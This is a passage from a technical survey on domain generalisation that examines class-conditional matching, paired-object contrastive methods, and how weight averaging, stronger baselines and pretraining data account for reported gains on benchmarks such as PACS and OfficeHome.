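In the sources, the offsets exactly cancel the differences in $x_c$, so $x_1$ has the same distribution in both domains within each class. A classifier that predicts class 1 when $x_1\ge1.5$ classifies every source item correctly. On the target, it correctly classifies all of class 0 but only a quarter of class 1, so its accuracy is 62.5%. The representation $x_1-x_2=x_c$ is better and gives 100% accuracy in every domain. It is not class-conditionally invariant, because within class 1 it ranges from 1 to 3 in one source and from 0 to 2 in the other.

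The example does not show that matching makes things worse, because plain training would also tend towards the line $x_1=1.5$, which is the maximum-margin classifier on the two inputs. Matching also permits an encoder that works on the target. An encoder that outputs only the sign of $x_c$ collapses each class to a point in every domain. An encoder that outputs only whether $x_1\ge1.5$ does the same in both sources but splits class 1 on the target. Both reach the minimum of a supervised contrastive loss on the sources, so minimising that loss does not favour the one that works on the target.

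Stable features often vary within a class from one domain to another, so the cancellation relies on a common condition even though it looks contrived. For example, people in different places write digits differently, and different hospitals see patients with different bodies. Mahajan and colleagues prove a positive result for class-conditional matching when the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain.

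Matching representations across domains can still fail in practice. One test of this used data with two features. The first has a simple linear relation to the class, but noise affects it for no items in the first source domain, 10% in the second and all in the target. The other is a "slab" feature, on which the classes occupy alternating bands. It is harder to learn, but its relation to the class is the same in every domain.

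| Method | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.0% | 57.6% |
| DANN, matching whole domains | 94.8% | 53.0% |
| DANN within each class | 96.0% | 55.9% |
| Matching means and covariances within each class | 96.0% | 64.7% |
| Random same-class pairs | 96.1% | 59.5% |
| Pairs with the same slab value | 97.8% | 77.8% |

Matching random same-class pairs gained only 1.9 points over plain training, well within the variation between runs, while matching pairs that shared a slab value gained 20 points. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the network learns the linear feature first because of simplicity bias, then keeps it because that feature can satisfy the matching condition.

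The two kinds of pair also differ for a simpler reason. Two random items of the same class differ in both features, so pulling them together penalises the use of either. Items with the same slab value differ only in the linear feature, so pulling them together penalises only the use of that feature. Likewise, in the running example, if the score is $a\,c+b\,s$ for colour $c$ and extracted shape $s$, the squared difference between the scores of a random red circle and a random blue circle averages $4a^2+1.28b^2$. If the pair is one image in red and the same image in blue, the extracted shapes agree and the squared difference is $4a^2$.

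The 77.8% is more of a ceiling than a result, since whoever chose those pairs had to know the stable feature already.

### Pairs from the same object

To decide which pairs to match, Mahajan and colleagues describe how the data arise. Each image shows an object, such as a particular patient or chair. The object determines the stable features, which determine the class. The domain and the object together determine the remaining features, such as lighting or viewpoint. Both sets of features produce the image.

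In this model, objects may be distributed differently across domains even within a class. One hospital's pneumonia patients may be older than another's. Knowing the class is therefore not enough to make the stable features independent of the domain, and class-conditional matching asks for something that the right representation does not satisfy. Knowing the object is enough. The condition becomes that images of the same object should have the same representation in every domain. As a training objective, this is

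$$\sum_{d}L_d(g\circ f)\;+\;\lambda\!\!\sum_{\substack{\Omega(j,k)=1\\ d_j\neq d_k}}\!\!\lVert f(x_j)-f(x_k)\rVert,$$

where $L_d$ is the classification loss in domain $d$ and $\Omega(j,k)=1$ if images $j$ and $k$ show the same object. The classification loss keeps the encoder from sending every image to one point.

Few datasets contain the same object in several domains. MatchDG, their method for ordinary data, guesses the pairs. It assumes that two items of the same class have more similar stable features than two items of different classes, and it proceeds as follows:

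1. Pair each image with a random image of the same class from another domain.
2. Train an encoder with a contrastive loss alone, using these pairs as positives and images of other classes as negatives.
3. Every few epochs, replace each positive with the nearest image of the same class from another domain, as measured in the current representation. Continue until training converges.
4. Use the resulting representation to choose the final pairs, and train a classifier with the objective above.

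The first three steps leave out the classification loss so that it cannot affect the choice of pairs. One risk is that the nearest image may be close for the wrong reason. In Colored MNIST, where both colours occur in both sources, the nearest digit of the same class could easily have the same colour, and such a pair does not train the model to ignore colour.

Rotated digits make a good test because every image exists at every angle, so the true pairs are known. Mahajan and colleagues trained on intermediate angles and tested on 0° and 90°.

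| Source angles | Plain training | Random same-class pairs | MatchDG | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |

True pairs help most when there are few source domains. In the two harder settings, MatchDG achieves about half of their benefit, although only 29% of its pairs are true, compared with 16% of those chosen by a plainly trained network. The pattern was similar on rotated pictures of clothing. With two source angles, accuracy was 26.1% for plain training, 33.0% for MatchDG and 41.8% for true pairs.

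Results on less artificial data were mixed. PACS has no true pairs across domains, because its drawings don't show the same dogs as its photographs. With an 18-layer ResNet, plain training scored 81.7%, training with random pairs 81.9%, and MatchDG 83.2%. A hybrid that also matched each image with altered copies of itself reached 84.4%. With a 50-layer ResNet, MatchDG's advantage over plain training fell to 0.4 points and the hybrid's to 1.8.

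The hardest test used chest X-rays from three collections. The researchers shifted every image without pneumonia downwards in the source collections, so position predicted the diagnosis. MatchDG beat plain training by 3.1 points on one target (58.2% against 55.1%), but trailed it by 1.9 and 0.2 points on the other two. The hybrid beat plain training by 9.2 and 4.2 points on two targets and trailed it by 0.3 on the third. As before, pairs known to show the same object helped more than guessed pairs.

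### Making the pairs

Image generators can now supply such pairs. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) locates the object in each training image, cuts it out with a segmentation model, and uses a diffusion model to paint four new backgrounds around it. The same bird then appears in front of a lake, a forest or a mountain, with its pixels unchanged. Contrastive pre-training treats two versions of the same bird as a positive pair. The method then fine-tunes the network with Group DRO, which uses labels for both class and background.

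On Waterbirds this reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for plain training. Most of that gain is possible without the generated pairs, because Group DRO alone scored 91.6% and retraining only the last layer scored 92.3%. The more useful comparison is the ablation that fine-tuned on the generated images but skipped the contrastive stage. It scored 89.6%, so using the images as pairs added 2.9 points. As extra training examples alone, the images seem to have added nothing over Group DRO.

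The advantage was clearer on MetaShift, where context also correlates with class. The full method scored 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for Group DRO and 72.8% for last-layer retraining. On NICO++, a third collection with such correlations, the full method scored 87.4%, almost the same as last-layer retraining at 87.3%. All three benchmarks test unfavourable combinations of class and context, which is easier than testing on a domain that never occurred in training. The method also requires the object to be separable from its surroundings. Changing the background could not, for example, turn a photographed dog into a sketched one.

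Annotation is the alternative when generated images would be hard to trust. SpurCon's most heavily weighted pairs, such as X-rays of one patient with and without a chest tube, show nearly the same object. Pairs of this kind accounted for most of SpurCon's gain on synthetic images. The patient's disease may have progressed between the two X-rays, however, so the match is not exact.

### Which part of the error matching can remove

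A low accuracy on the target does not reveal whether the encoder or the classifier is at fault. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the causes by measuring four error rates with the encoder held fixed:

- $e'_0$: the trained classifier's error on the sources;
- $e'_1$: the target error of the best classifier fitted to the target alone;
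- $e'_2$: the target error of the best single classifier fitted to the sources and the target together;
- $e'_3$: the trained classifier's error on the target.

The target error is then a sum of differences:

$$e'_3=e'_0+(e'_1-e'_0)+(e'_2-e'_1)+(e'_3-e'_2).$$

The terms are the error already present on the sources, the loss of class information on the target, the misalignment between sources and target, and the error from choosing the wrong classifier. Galstyan and colleagues assume equal class frequencies in every domain, but we can calculate the terms without that assumption. The table shows the values calculated this way for the running example with a reversed target, and for the counterexample above when the encoder outputs $x_1$.

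| Part of the target error | Colour and shape encoded | Shape only | Counterexample, $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already present on the sources | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Class information lost on the target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misalignment | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Wrong classifier | 70% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Total | 90% | 20% | 37.5% |

Removing colour eliminates the last two parts, the ones that invariance can address, but raises the source error. Galstyan and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the representation is class-conditionally invariant across both the sources and the target, the target error is also zero. In the counterexample, the invariance does not extend to the target, and most of the error is misalignment. Even a classifier trained on target data as well would misclassify a quarter of the target if it also had to work on the sources.

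Their experiments showed both problems. In their version of Colored MNIST, each digit has its own artificial colour in each domain, so an unseen domain brings entirely new colours. Every algorithm, including plain training, made the source domains indistinguishable in the representation, but only one extended this invariance to the unseen domains. With the others, the unseen domains remained easy to tell apart from the sources, and error there was usually above 80%, almost all of it from misalignment or the wrong classifier. The successful method penalises statistical dependence between representation and domain. With a strong enough penalty, its error on the unseen domains fell to 9%, the same as on the sources.

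The results differed on Camelyon17, which contains images of lymph node tissue, with or without tumour, from five hospitals. For the better models, the largest part of the error was lost class information, which a matching penalty does not restore. How well a model matched the domains did not correlate with its error. After the first few epochs, even plain training made the hospitals harder to distinguish, and from then on, how much class information survived on unseen hospitals varied greatly between runs.

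Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose representation made the hospitals easy to tell apart, and trained only a linear classifier on top. Error on the test hospital was 7.7% (7.0% without weight decay), compared with 28.7% for a network trained in full. This shows that a good result doesn't require invariance. It is weaker evidence on whether invariance does harm, because the fully trained network had a different architecture and started from random weights.

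### How far the classes move

Theory specific to contrastive learning locates the difficulty in the same place. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, study a simple classifier that compares an item's representation with the mean representation of each class. Suppose that no class mean moves by more than $\epsilon$ between pre-training and the new domain, that no representation is longer than $R$, and that $C$ limits how fast the loss can change. With one negative per anchor and a probability $p$ that the negative happens to share the anchor's class, their argument gives

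$$L_{\text{new}}\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{con}}-p}{1-p}+(\text{sampling error})+2CR\,\epsilon.$$

The last term has a minus sign in the paper, which would mean that a larger shift improves the guarantee. But the limit on the loss gives a plus sign, which matches the paper's discussion of the term as a penalty that grows at most linearly with the shift.

Contrastive training reduces the first term but has no direct control over $\epsilon$, because the new domain is absent from training. The penalty also grows quickly. With representations of length 1 and the hinge loss, a classifier that gives every class the same score has a loss of 1. A shift of 0.5 alone adds 1 to the bound, so at that size the bound guarantees nothing useful. The proof also assumes that only the class means move, while the items being classified still come from the original distribution.

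The experiments support the emphasis on class means. Alvandi and Rezaei pre-trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 and tested it on versions of the images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the class means moved further from their original positions. This relation held when they estimated the original means from clusters instead of the true class labels. But severe corruption would be expected to both move the means and lower accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that displaced means alone caused the errors.

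### What the representation has to keep

If matching can remove useful information, we should check what a method preserves as well as what it aligns. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, distinguish the conditions a model must meet to succeed from those that would guarantee success. They identify two necessary conditions. The model must be optimal on every source domain, and the encoder must keep all the input's information about the stable features, though it may keep other information too.

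A model that is optimal on the source domains will generalise if any one of three further conditions holds: the encoder outputs only the stable information, the sources cover every combination of stable and spurious features, or the model is also optimal under every change to the input that leaves the stable features alone. Nobody can verify any of these with only a handful of sources. A method that aims for one of them may therefore fail, and Vuong and colleagues argue that existing methods often do because they violate a necessary condition in the attempt. For example, matching whole domains whose class frequencies differ raises the loss on the sources.

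The theory assumes that the input determines the stable information well enough for one model to be best in every domain. The running example breaks this assumption because its images are poor. The best predictor for the sources uses colour, but a reversed target would require using colour the opposite way, so no model is optimal in both.

Compressing the representation provides evidence for the second necessary condition. Vuong and colleagues penalised the amount of information in the representation and raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 100. Average accuracy on PACS fell from 88.1% to 75.8%. When sketches were the target domain, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, but it hardly changed when photos were the target. Sketches lack texture and colour, so a network that keeps only what it needs to classify photos, paintings and cartoons may well have discarded the outlines.

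The paper's own method groups images by the model's predicted class probabilities and matches domains only within each group. If the predictions are optimal, the label frequencies within a group are the same in every domain, so matching need not raise the loss. Averaged over five benchmarks, the method scored 64.6%, compared with 63.3% for plain training and 62.0% for DANN applied within each true class. With weight averaging, the scores were 67.9%, 66.9% and 66.8%, respectively.

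Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, go further and argue for keeping domain-specific information. If the representation and label have the same joint distribution in every source domain, the representation can be no more informative about the class than the least informative domain allows. For example, if photos carry 1 bit of information about the class and blurred sketches carry 0.6, matching loses at least 0.4 bits on the photos. This theorem holds when one predictor could have been optimal in all the domains. It concerns stricter matching than contrastive losses are designed to produce, because it also requires equal class frequencies across domains.

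A second theorem shows that discarding label information raises the lowest achievable target loss by at least the amount discarded. However, reaching that lowest loss requires fitting the classifier with target labels. For a classifier trained on the sources, the extra information helps only if the classifier learns to use it in a way that carries over to the target. In the running example with a reversed target, when the representation keeps colour, a classifier fitted with target labels can reach 10% error, while one trained on the sources has 90% error.

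The practical proposal of Long and colleagues is to replace the linear classifier with a mixture of Gaussian distributions for each class:

$$p(h\mid y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{yk}\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_{yk},\Sigma_{yk}).$$

With two to five components per class, photographed and sketched dogs can form separate clusters that both count as dogs, and the method does not force them together. It also shuffles features that seem irrelevant to the class, to block spurious ones. With an 18-layer ResNet it scored 64.5% on OfficeHome, against 60.5% for plain training and 64.0% for the proxy-based contrastive method PCL. It also scored higher than PCL on PACS (83.4% against 82.6%) and TerraIncognita (44.9% against 43.2%). Merging a class's clusters is evidently not essential, though the method's advantage over PCL, which tolerates some distance between domains, is small.

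Domain information may also help when the relation between stable features and class changes from one domain to another. A blurry brown animal is more likely to be a deer in one forest and an antelope on another continent. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for such cases, called LADDER, which trains a separate classifier for each source domain on features meant to exclude style. It then compares the style of the target images with that of each source, and averages the classifiers' scores with more weight on the sources most similar in style. This relaxes the usual rules of domain generalisation because it requires a set of unlabelled target images at test time, although the networks don't change.

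On satellite images from different years, LADDER scored 50.2%, plain training 46.7%, and equal weights for every source classifier 49.7%, so LADDER's weights added only half a point. The weights mattered more on wildlife photographs from different camera locations, where LADDER scored 61.7%, equal weights 44.4% and plain training 42.3%. The gain was mostly on common species. When averaged over species instead of images, LADDER's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 11.6%, almost the same as plain training's 11.2% and below the 14.7% of ARM-CML, which adapts its predictions to the average features of the target images.

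## How much of the accuracy on unseen domains comes from the contrastive term

A gain over plain training means little if the plain training was done poorly. Before 2020, papers on domain generalisation also differed in their networks, augmentation and tuning, so it was hard to tell how much of a reported gain came from the new method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz designed DomainBed to remove those differences. They tested plain training and eight purpose-built methods with the same procedure on seven datasets, and compared the results under source validation, leave-one-source-out validation and the oracle.

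For each method and target domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and trained a network with each. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, and trained 45,900 networks in all. Their error bars therefore include luck in the hyperparameter search, which researchers leave out if they rerun only their best setting.

Under source validation, plain training averaged 67.0%. The best method, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, averaged 67.2%. The largest gain under any validation rule was 0.9 points, for a related method, MMD, under leave-one-source-out validation. All of that gain came from Colored MNIST, where MMD's standard error was 3.0 points. Some methods did better on particular datasets. Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, scored 69.0% on OfficeHome,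 against 67.5% for plain training, but scored 1.6 points lower than plain training on DomainNet.

Plain training also beat the best published results the researchers had found, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome. They suspected that the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, and noted that older methods might improve with the same changes. The first version of DomainBed therefore gave contrastive losses a stronger baseline to beat, but none of its eight methods was contrastive.

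### The same method against different baselines

The table below compares methods on five benchmarks, using a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. The first row comes from DomainBed. The others come from Wei and colleagues or from *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023), a paper on improving plain training. SWAD is a form of weight averaging.

| Method | Weight averaging | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
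|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, DomainBed | no | 85.7% | 77.4% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Plain training, later figures | no | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| SelfReg | no | 85.6% | 77.8% | 67.9% | 47.0% | 42.8% | 64.2% |
| SWAD | yes | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| PCL | unclear | 88.7% | 78.0% | 71.6% | 52.1% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| CORAL with SWAD | yes | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 67.3% |
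| MIRO with SWAD | yes | 88.4% | 79.6% | 72.4% | 52.9% | 47.0% | 68.1% |
| DCCL | yes | 89.1% | 80.0% | 73.5% | 53.7% | 47.5% | 68.8% |

Whether SelfReg, which uses only positive pairs, beats plain training depends on which baseline result is used. Compared with DomainBed's baseline, it scores 0.1 points lower on PACS and 1.6 higher on DomainNet. Compared with the later baseline, it scores 1.4 points higher on PACS and 1.2 lower on DomainNet. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it equals one baseline and beats the other by 0.4 points, so these figures show no clear gain from its loss.

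The two baselines both use plain training with the same kind of network, yet their accuracy differs by 1.5 points on PACS and 2.8 on DomainNet. The reported errors on those datasets are only 0.1 to 0.5 points, because they measure chance variation within one set-up and exclude differences between set-ups. This affects most comparisons in the field, since researchers often copy baseline figures from earlier papers, as Wei and colleagues did wherever they could.

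### Separating weight averaging from the contrastive loss

SWAD leaves the classification loss unchanged and averages the parameters $\theta$ over a stretch of training from step $t_0$ to step $t_1$:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_1-t_0+1}\sum_{t=t_0}^{t_1}\theta_t.$$

The loss on the source validation data determines where the stretch begins and ends. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

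Teterwak and colleagues give several reasons why averaging may help, none of which involves pairs of examples or domain labels. The averaged parameters tend to lie in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to them make little difference. The averaged network also behaves somewhat like an ensemble of the networks from different points in training, and its parameters stay closer to the pretrained starting point than the final ones do.

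DCCL, Wei and colleagues' method for linking domains and preserving pretrained features, includes weight averaging. Their code builds on SWAD's, and the first row of their ablation, which has none of DCCL's own parts, matches SWAD's accuracy on all four OfficeHome domains. The figures in the row they label "MIRO" match those that Teterwak and colleagues give for MIRO with SWAD, so that row includes averaging too. MIRO alone has an average accuracy of 65.9%. The comparison in Wei and colleagues' tables is therefore uneven, because some rows include averaging and others don't.

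DCCL's average gain over plain training is 4.6 points, and SWAD alone accounts for 2.7 of them. The split varies by benchmark:

| | DCCL's gain over plain training | From weight averaging | Added by DCCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| VLCS | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| OfficeHome | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 5.9 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| DomainNet | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Dividing the gain this way attributes to averaging any improvement that either part could have achieved alone. Results for MIRO show that such gains can overlap, since it adds 1.7 points to plain training but only 1.2 to SWAD. On PACS, its contribution falls from 1.2 points to 0.3. Wei and colleagues report no run of DCCL without averaging, so its overlap is unknown.

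Only part of the 1.9 points that DCCL adds on average comes from contrasting examples. MIRO, which preserves pretrained features without a contrastive loss, adds 1.2 points to SWAD. In DCCL's ablation on OfficeHome, most of the gain also came from the parts that use the pretrained network. With those parts in place, linking domains through cross-domain positives and stronger augmentation added only 0.4 points.

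The contrastive loss, which includes anchoring, doesn't need much weight. With the reconstruction loss in place, accuracy on OfficeHome was 72.0% without the contrastive loss, 73.3% with a weight of 0.1, 73.5% with a weight of 1 and 73.1% with a weight of 5. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference from SWAD.

Chance is also unlikely to explain DCCL's lead over SWAD, which is at least 0.9 points on every benchmark. Wei and colleagues averaged three runs and report errors of 0.0 to 0.2 points for DCCL, while SWAD's are 0.1 to 0.3. But chance could easily explain the 0.4 points from linking domains in the full method if the version without that part has an error similar to the full method's 0.2. They don't report an error for that version.

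PCL, which compares examples with class proxies, is harder to judge because Wei and colleagues don't say whether its figures include weight averaging (SWAD). If the figures include it, the contrastive part adds only 0.3 points to SWAD on average. If not, PCL gains 3.0 points over plain training, slightly more than SWAD alone. Either way, CORAL with SWAD does as well on average without any contrastive loss.

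Contrastive methods have a larger advantage in two harder settings. With an 18-layer ResNet on OfficeHome, plain training scored 60.2%, SWAD 62.1%, PCL 65.0% and DCCL 67.5%, so averaging accounts for only about a quarter of DCCL's gain. With 5% of the labels and the larger network, the same methods scored 41.2%, 46.4%, 50.8% and 57.5%. MIRO reached 66.2% in the first setting and 53.2% in the second, so preserving pretrained features again explains much of the improvement. PCL's lead over SWAD with few labels is better evidence for contrastive losses, but it shrank from 4.4 points with 5% of the labels to 0.9 with 10%.

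### What a better baseline changes

Teterwak and colleagues examined parts of plain training that DomainBed had left fixed. Their baseline, ERM++, makes these changes:

- It trains until accuracy on the source validation data stops improving, cuts the learning rate to a tenth, and continues until the third such plateau or an upper limit on the number of steps. DomainBed's fixed number of steps had stopped some networks too early.
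- It then retrains on all the source data, including the fifth that had served for validation.
- It starts from weights pretrained with AugMix, a method that trains a network to give consistent predictions for differently altered copies of an image.
- It averages the parameters, trains the new classifier for a few hundred steps before updating the encoder, and lets the network's normalisation statistics adapt to the source data.

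ERM++ averaged 68.9% on the five benchmarks, about the same as DCCL's 68.8%, although it minimises only the classification loss. Removing weight averaging lowered the average to 65.9%, the largest drop in the ablation. Using standard ImageNet weights instead of AugMix weights gave 67.6%, and skipping the final retraining gave 67.7%.

The comparison between ERM++ and DCCL is fairer when both start from standard weights. DCCL then leads by 1.2 points on average, even though ERM++ trains on more of the source data. Most of that lead comes from TerraIncognita, where DCCL is 4.5 points ahead, while on DomainNet it is 1.1 points behind. DCCL's extra parts seem to help, but much of its advantage over ordinary plain training can be achieved without them.

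Gains also shrink as the baseline improves. MIRO adds 1.7 points to plain training but only 0.5 to ERM++. A contrastive term might lose some of its benefit in the same way, but Teterwak and colleagues did not add one to ERM++.

The choice of starting weights can matter more than any of these losses. With four sets of ImageNet weights for the same 50-layer ResNet, average accuracy ranged from 62.3% to 68.4%. Higher accuracy on ImageNet did not guarantee a better average, since the worst set scored 80.4% on ImageNet and the best scored 79.0%. With a vision transformer, the average rose from 65.3% with ImageNet weights to 76.9% with CLIP weights.

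### Images that pretraining had already matched to their labels

CLIP was itself pretrained with a contrastive loss, on images and their captions. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested how much later methods depend on what this pretraining has already achieved.

They measured how well CLIP matched each test image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. For an image $x$ and a text $t_y$ such as "a photo of a dog", the alignment score is the cosine similarity

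$$A(x,y)=\frac{f_I(x)\cdot f_T(t_y)}{\lVert f_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(t_y)\rVert},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The researchers discarded images with scores below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the name of the class in writing. They divided the rest at 0.21, roughly where accuracy began to rise. They trained each method on the full source data and applied the split only when testing. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

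| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO with simple weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that included the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, one of the strongest methods, keeps both the network's weights and its outputs close to CLIP's. It came within about 6 points of a network trained on the target domain when the images were well matched, but fell 19 points short when they were not. On both kinds of image, plain training was less accurate than CLIP without fine-tuning.

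Much of this pattern comes from TerraIncognita, where CLIPood scored 19.9% on poorly matched images and the network trained on the target scored 83.2%. Without that benchmark, CLIPood's shortfall would be 0.4 points on well-matched images and 7.6 on poorly matched ones. Poorly matched images are also harder in general, as the object in them tends to be smaller and even training on the target gave lower accuracy on them. Still, a method that had learned features that carry over to new domains should have narrowed the gap more than these methods did.

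Teterwak and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that accuracy depends on whether the pretraining data contain a similar-looking image. They found the nearest pretraining image for each test image and compared the similarity of the two with accuracy. Similarity was much more weakly related to accuracy than the alignment score was, so having a similar image appears to matter less than how well pretraining matched the image to its label.

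The study tested no method that adds a pairwise loss between images from different source domains, so it does not measure what such a loss contributes. But DCCL relies on pretrained features, and its lead over PCL on OfficeHome depends on the pretrained network. The lead was 1.9 points with a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, 3.4 with a CLIP transformer, and 9.3 with a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images.

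DCCL scored 78.9% on OfficeHome when it started from CLIP. Teterwak and colleagues report that CLIP scored 82.3% there without any fine-tuning and 85.9% after fine-tuning with ERM++. The comparison is rough because the CLIP networks may differ in size, but it suggests that with a strong pretrained model, adding a contrastive term can matter less than preserving what the model already does well.

### Target domains in the pretraining data

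A domain absent from the source data may still be common in the pretraining data. If CLIP was trained on millions of sketches, then a test that holds out the PACS sketches does not measure generalisation to a new style.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tested this by controlling CLIP's training data. They labelled images by hand as natural images or renditions, such as sketches and paintings, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. The classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from about 200 million web images. The researchers set the threshold so that about 98% of accepted images would be correctly classified, and left out the many uncertain ones.

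They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large datasets and tested them on cleaned versions of standard benchmarks.

| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Adding renditions to the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. The pattern also held for smaller training sets of 4 to 57 million images, where a model trained only on natural images was roughly 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on the same number of random web images.

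All these models used the same contrastive loss, so the difference came from the data. A likely reason is that a caption can link a photo of a dog to a sketch of a dog only if the training set contains both, much as cross-domain positives can link only source domains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained on the same data were similarly robust whether they used CLIP's loss, a self-supervised contrastive loss or ordinary supervision. CLIP's success on sketches is therefore weak evidence that contrastive objectives generalise better to unseen styles.

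The usual benchmarks overlap with web data to different degrees. In the ERM++ study, Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large web collection of the kind used to train CLIP models, for near-identical copies of 200 images from each of several datasets. They found copies of 9% of the PACS images, 8% of the OfficeHome images and 7.5% of the DomainNet images, but none for VLCS, TerraIncognita or two other datasets, one of satellite images and one of lymph node tissue.

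The gain from starting with CLIP instead of a ResNet varied in a similar way. It was 11.2 points on OfficeHome and 6.4 on PACS, but only 0.1 on the satellite images. On the tissue images it was 4.3 points despite the lack of copies, so overlap does not explain the whole gain. The two networks also have different architectures.

This problem is smaller for the comparison of SelfReg, PCL and DCCL above, because it uses networks pretrained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up about 1% of ImageNet and about 14% of the web images. Sketches are therefore much closer to an unseen domain for those networks than for CLIP, although photos are not.

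### Medical, wildlife and text data

Wei and colleagues also tested DCCL on two datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks in which the data change in realistic ways. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and iWildCam contains wildlife photos from different camera locations.

| | Plain training | PCL | DCCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.7% |
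| Camelyon17, worst accuracy | 68.3% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| iWildCam, F1 score | 31.3% | 30.2% | 32.7% |

The improvement on Camelyon17 is larger than on any of the five standard benchmarks with full labels. But the table has no error bars and no row for weight averaging alone, so it doesn't show whether the contrastive loss caused the improvement. Galstyan and colleagues also found that results on this dataset can vary a lot between runs. On iWildCam, PCL scored below plain training, while DCCL gained 1.4 points.

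For text, Beigi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Attribution in LLM-Generated Disinformation*, added the supervised contrastive loss to a classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model. The classifier had to tell whether ChatGPT, Llama 2 or Vicuna had written a piece of disinformation. The domains were three ways of prompting the models: asking them to write freely, to rewrite an existing text or to paraphrase one. The table gives the accuracy on each domain after training on the other two.

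| Target domain | BERT | BERT with contrastive loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased texts | 54.8% | 59.1% | 4.4 |
| Rewritten texts | 68.9% | 70.8% | 1.9 |
| Open-ended texts | 54.1% | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Both versions use the same encoder and differ mainly in the added loss, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of that loss. Accuracy on the target also rose by 0.7 to 12.1 points in all six tests that used a single source domain.

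The size of the effect is uncertain. Beigi and colleagues averaged three runs but reported no error bars, and each domain had only 200 test texts. At an accuracy near 55%, that gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and more training runs on the same texts would not reduce it. They also chose the temperature by trying six values on the transfer to open-ended texts, so the gain they report there, the largest of the three, is probably too high.

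Changing the encoder sometimes made more difference than changing the loss. DeBERTa, a later language model, scored 78.9% on rewritten texts with plain training, 8 points above BERT with the contrastive loss. On paraphrased texts it scored 18.7%, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three models. Beigi and colleagues did not combine DeBERTa with the contrastive loss, so it is unclear whether the loss helps encoders other than BERT.

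### Comparisons from 2026

DomainBed's procedure is still in use. Cao and colleagues choose models by validation on the source domains, as does *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which averages results over three random seeds and uses no target data in any choice.

Stronger baselines can still erase reported gains. The non-contrastive method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) improved average accuracy on PACS by more than 2 points in the main experiments. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole 18-layer ResNet with photos as the target domain, the method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for plain training and 95.2% for invariant risk minimisation. Photos leave little room for improvement after ImageNet pretraining, so this does not rule out a gain on sketches or cartoons.

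When class frequencies also differ between domains, simple methods can beat plain training by more than chance would explain. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports average accuracies of 78.6% for plain training, 79.6% for CORAL and 80.2% for Mixup, each with an error of 0.1 points. A contrastive loss designed for such data, like Cao and colleagues', needs to beat Mixup as well as plain training.

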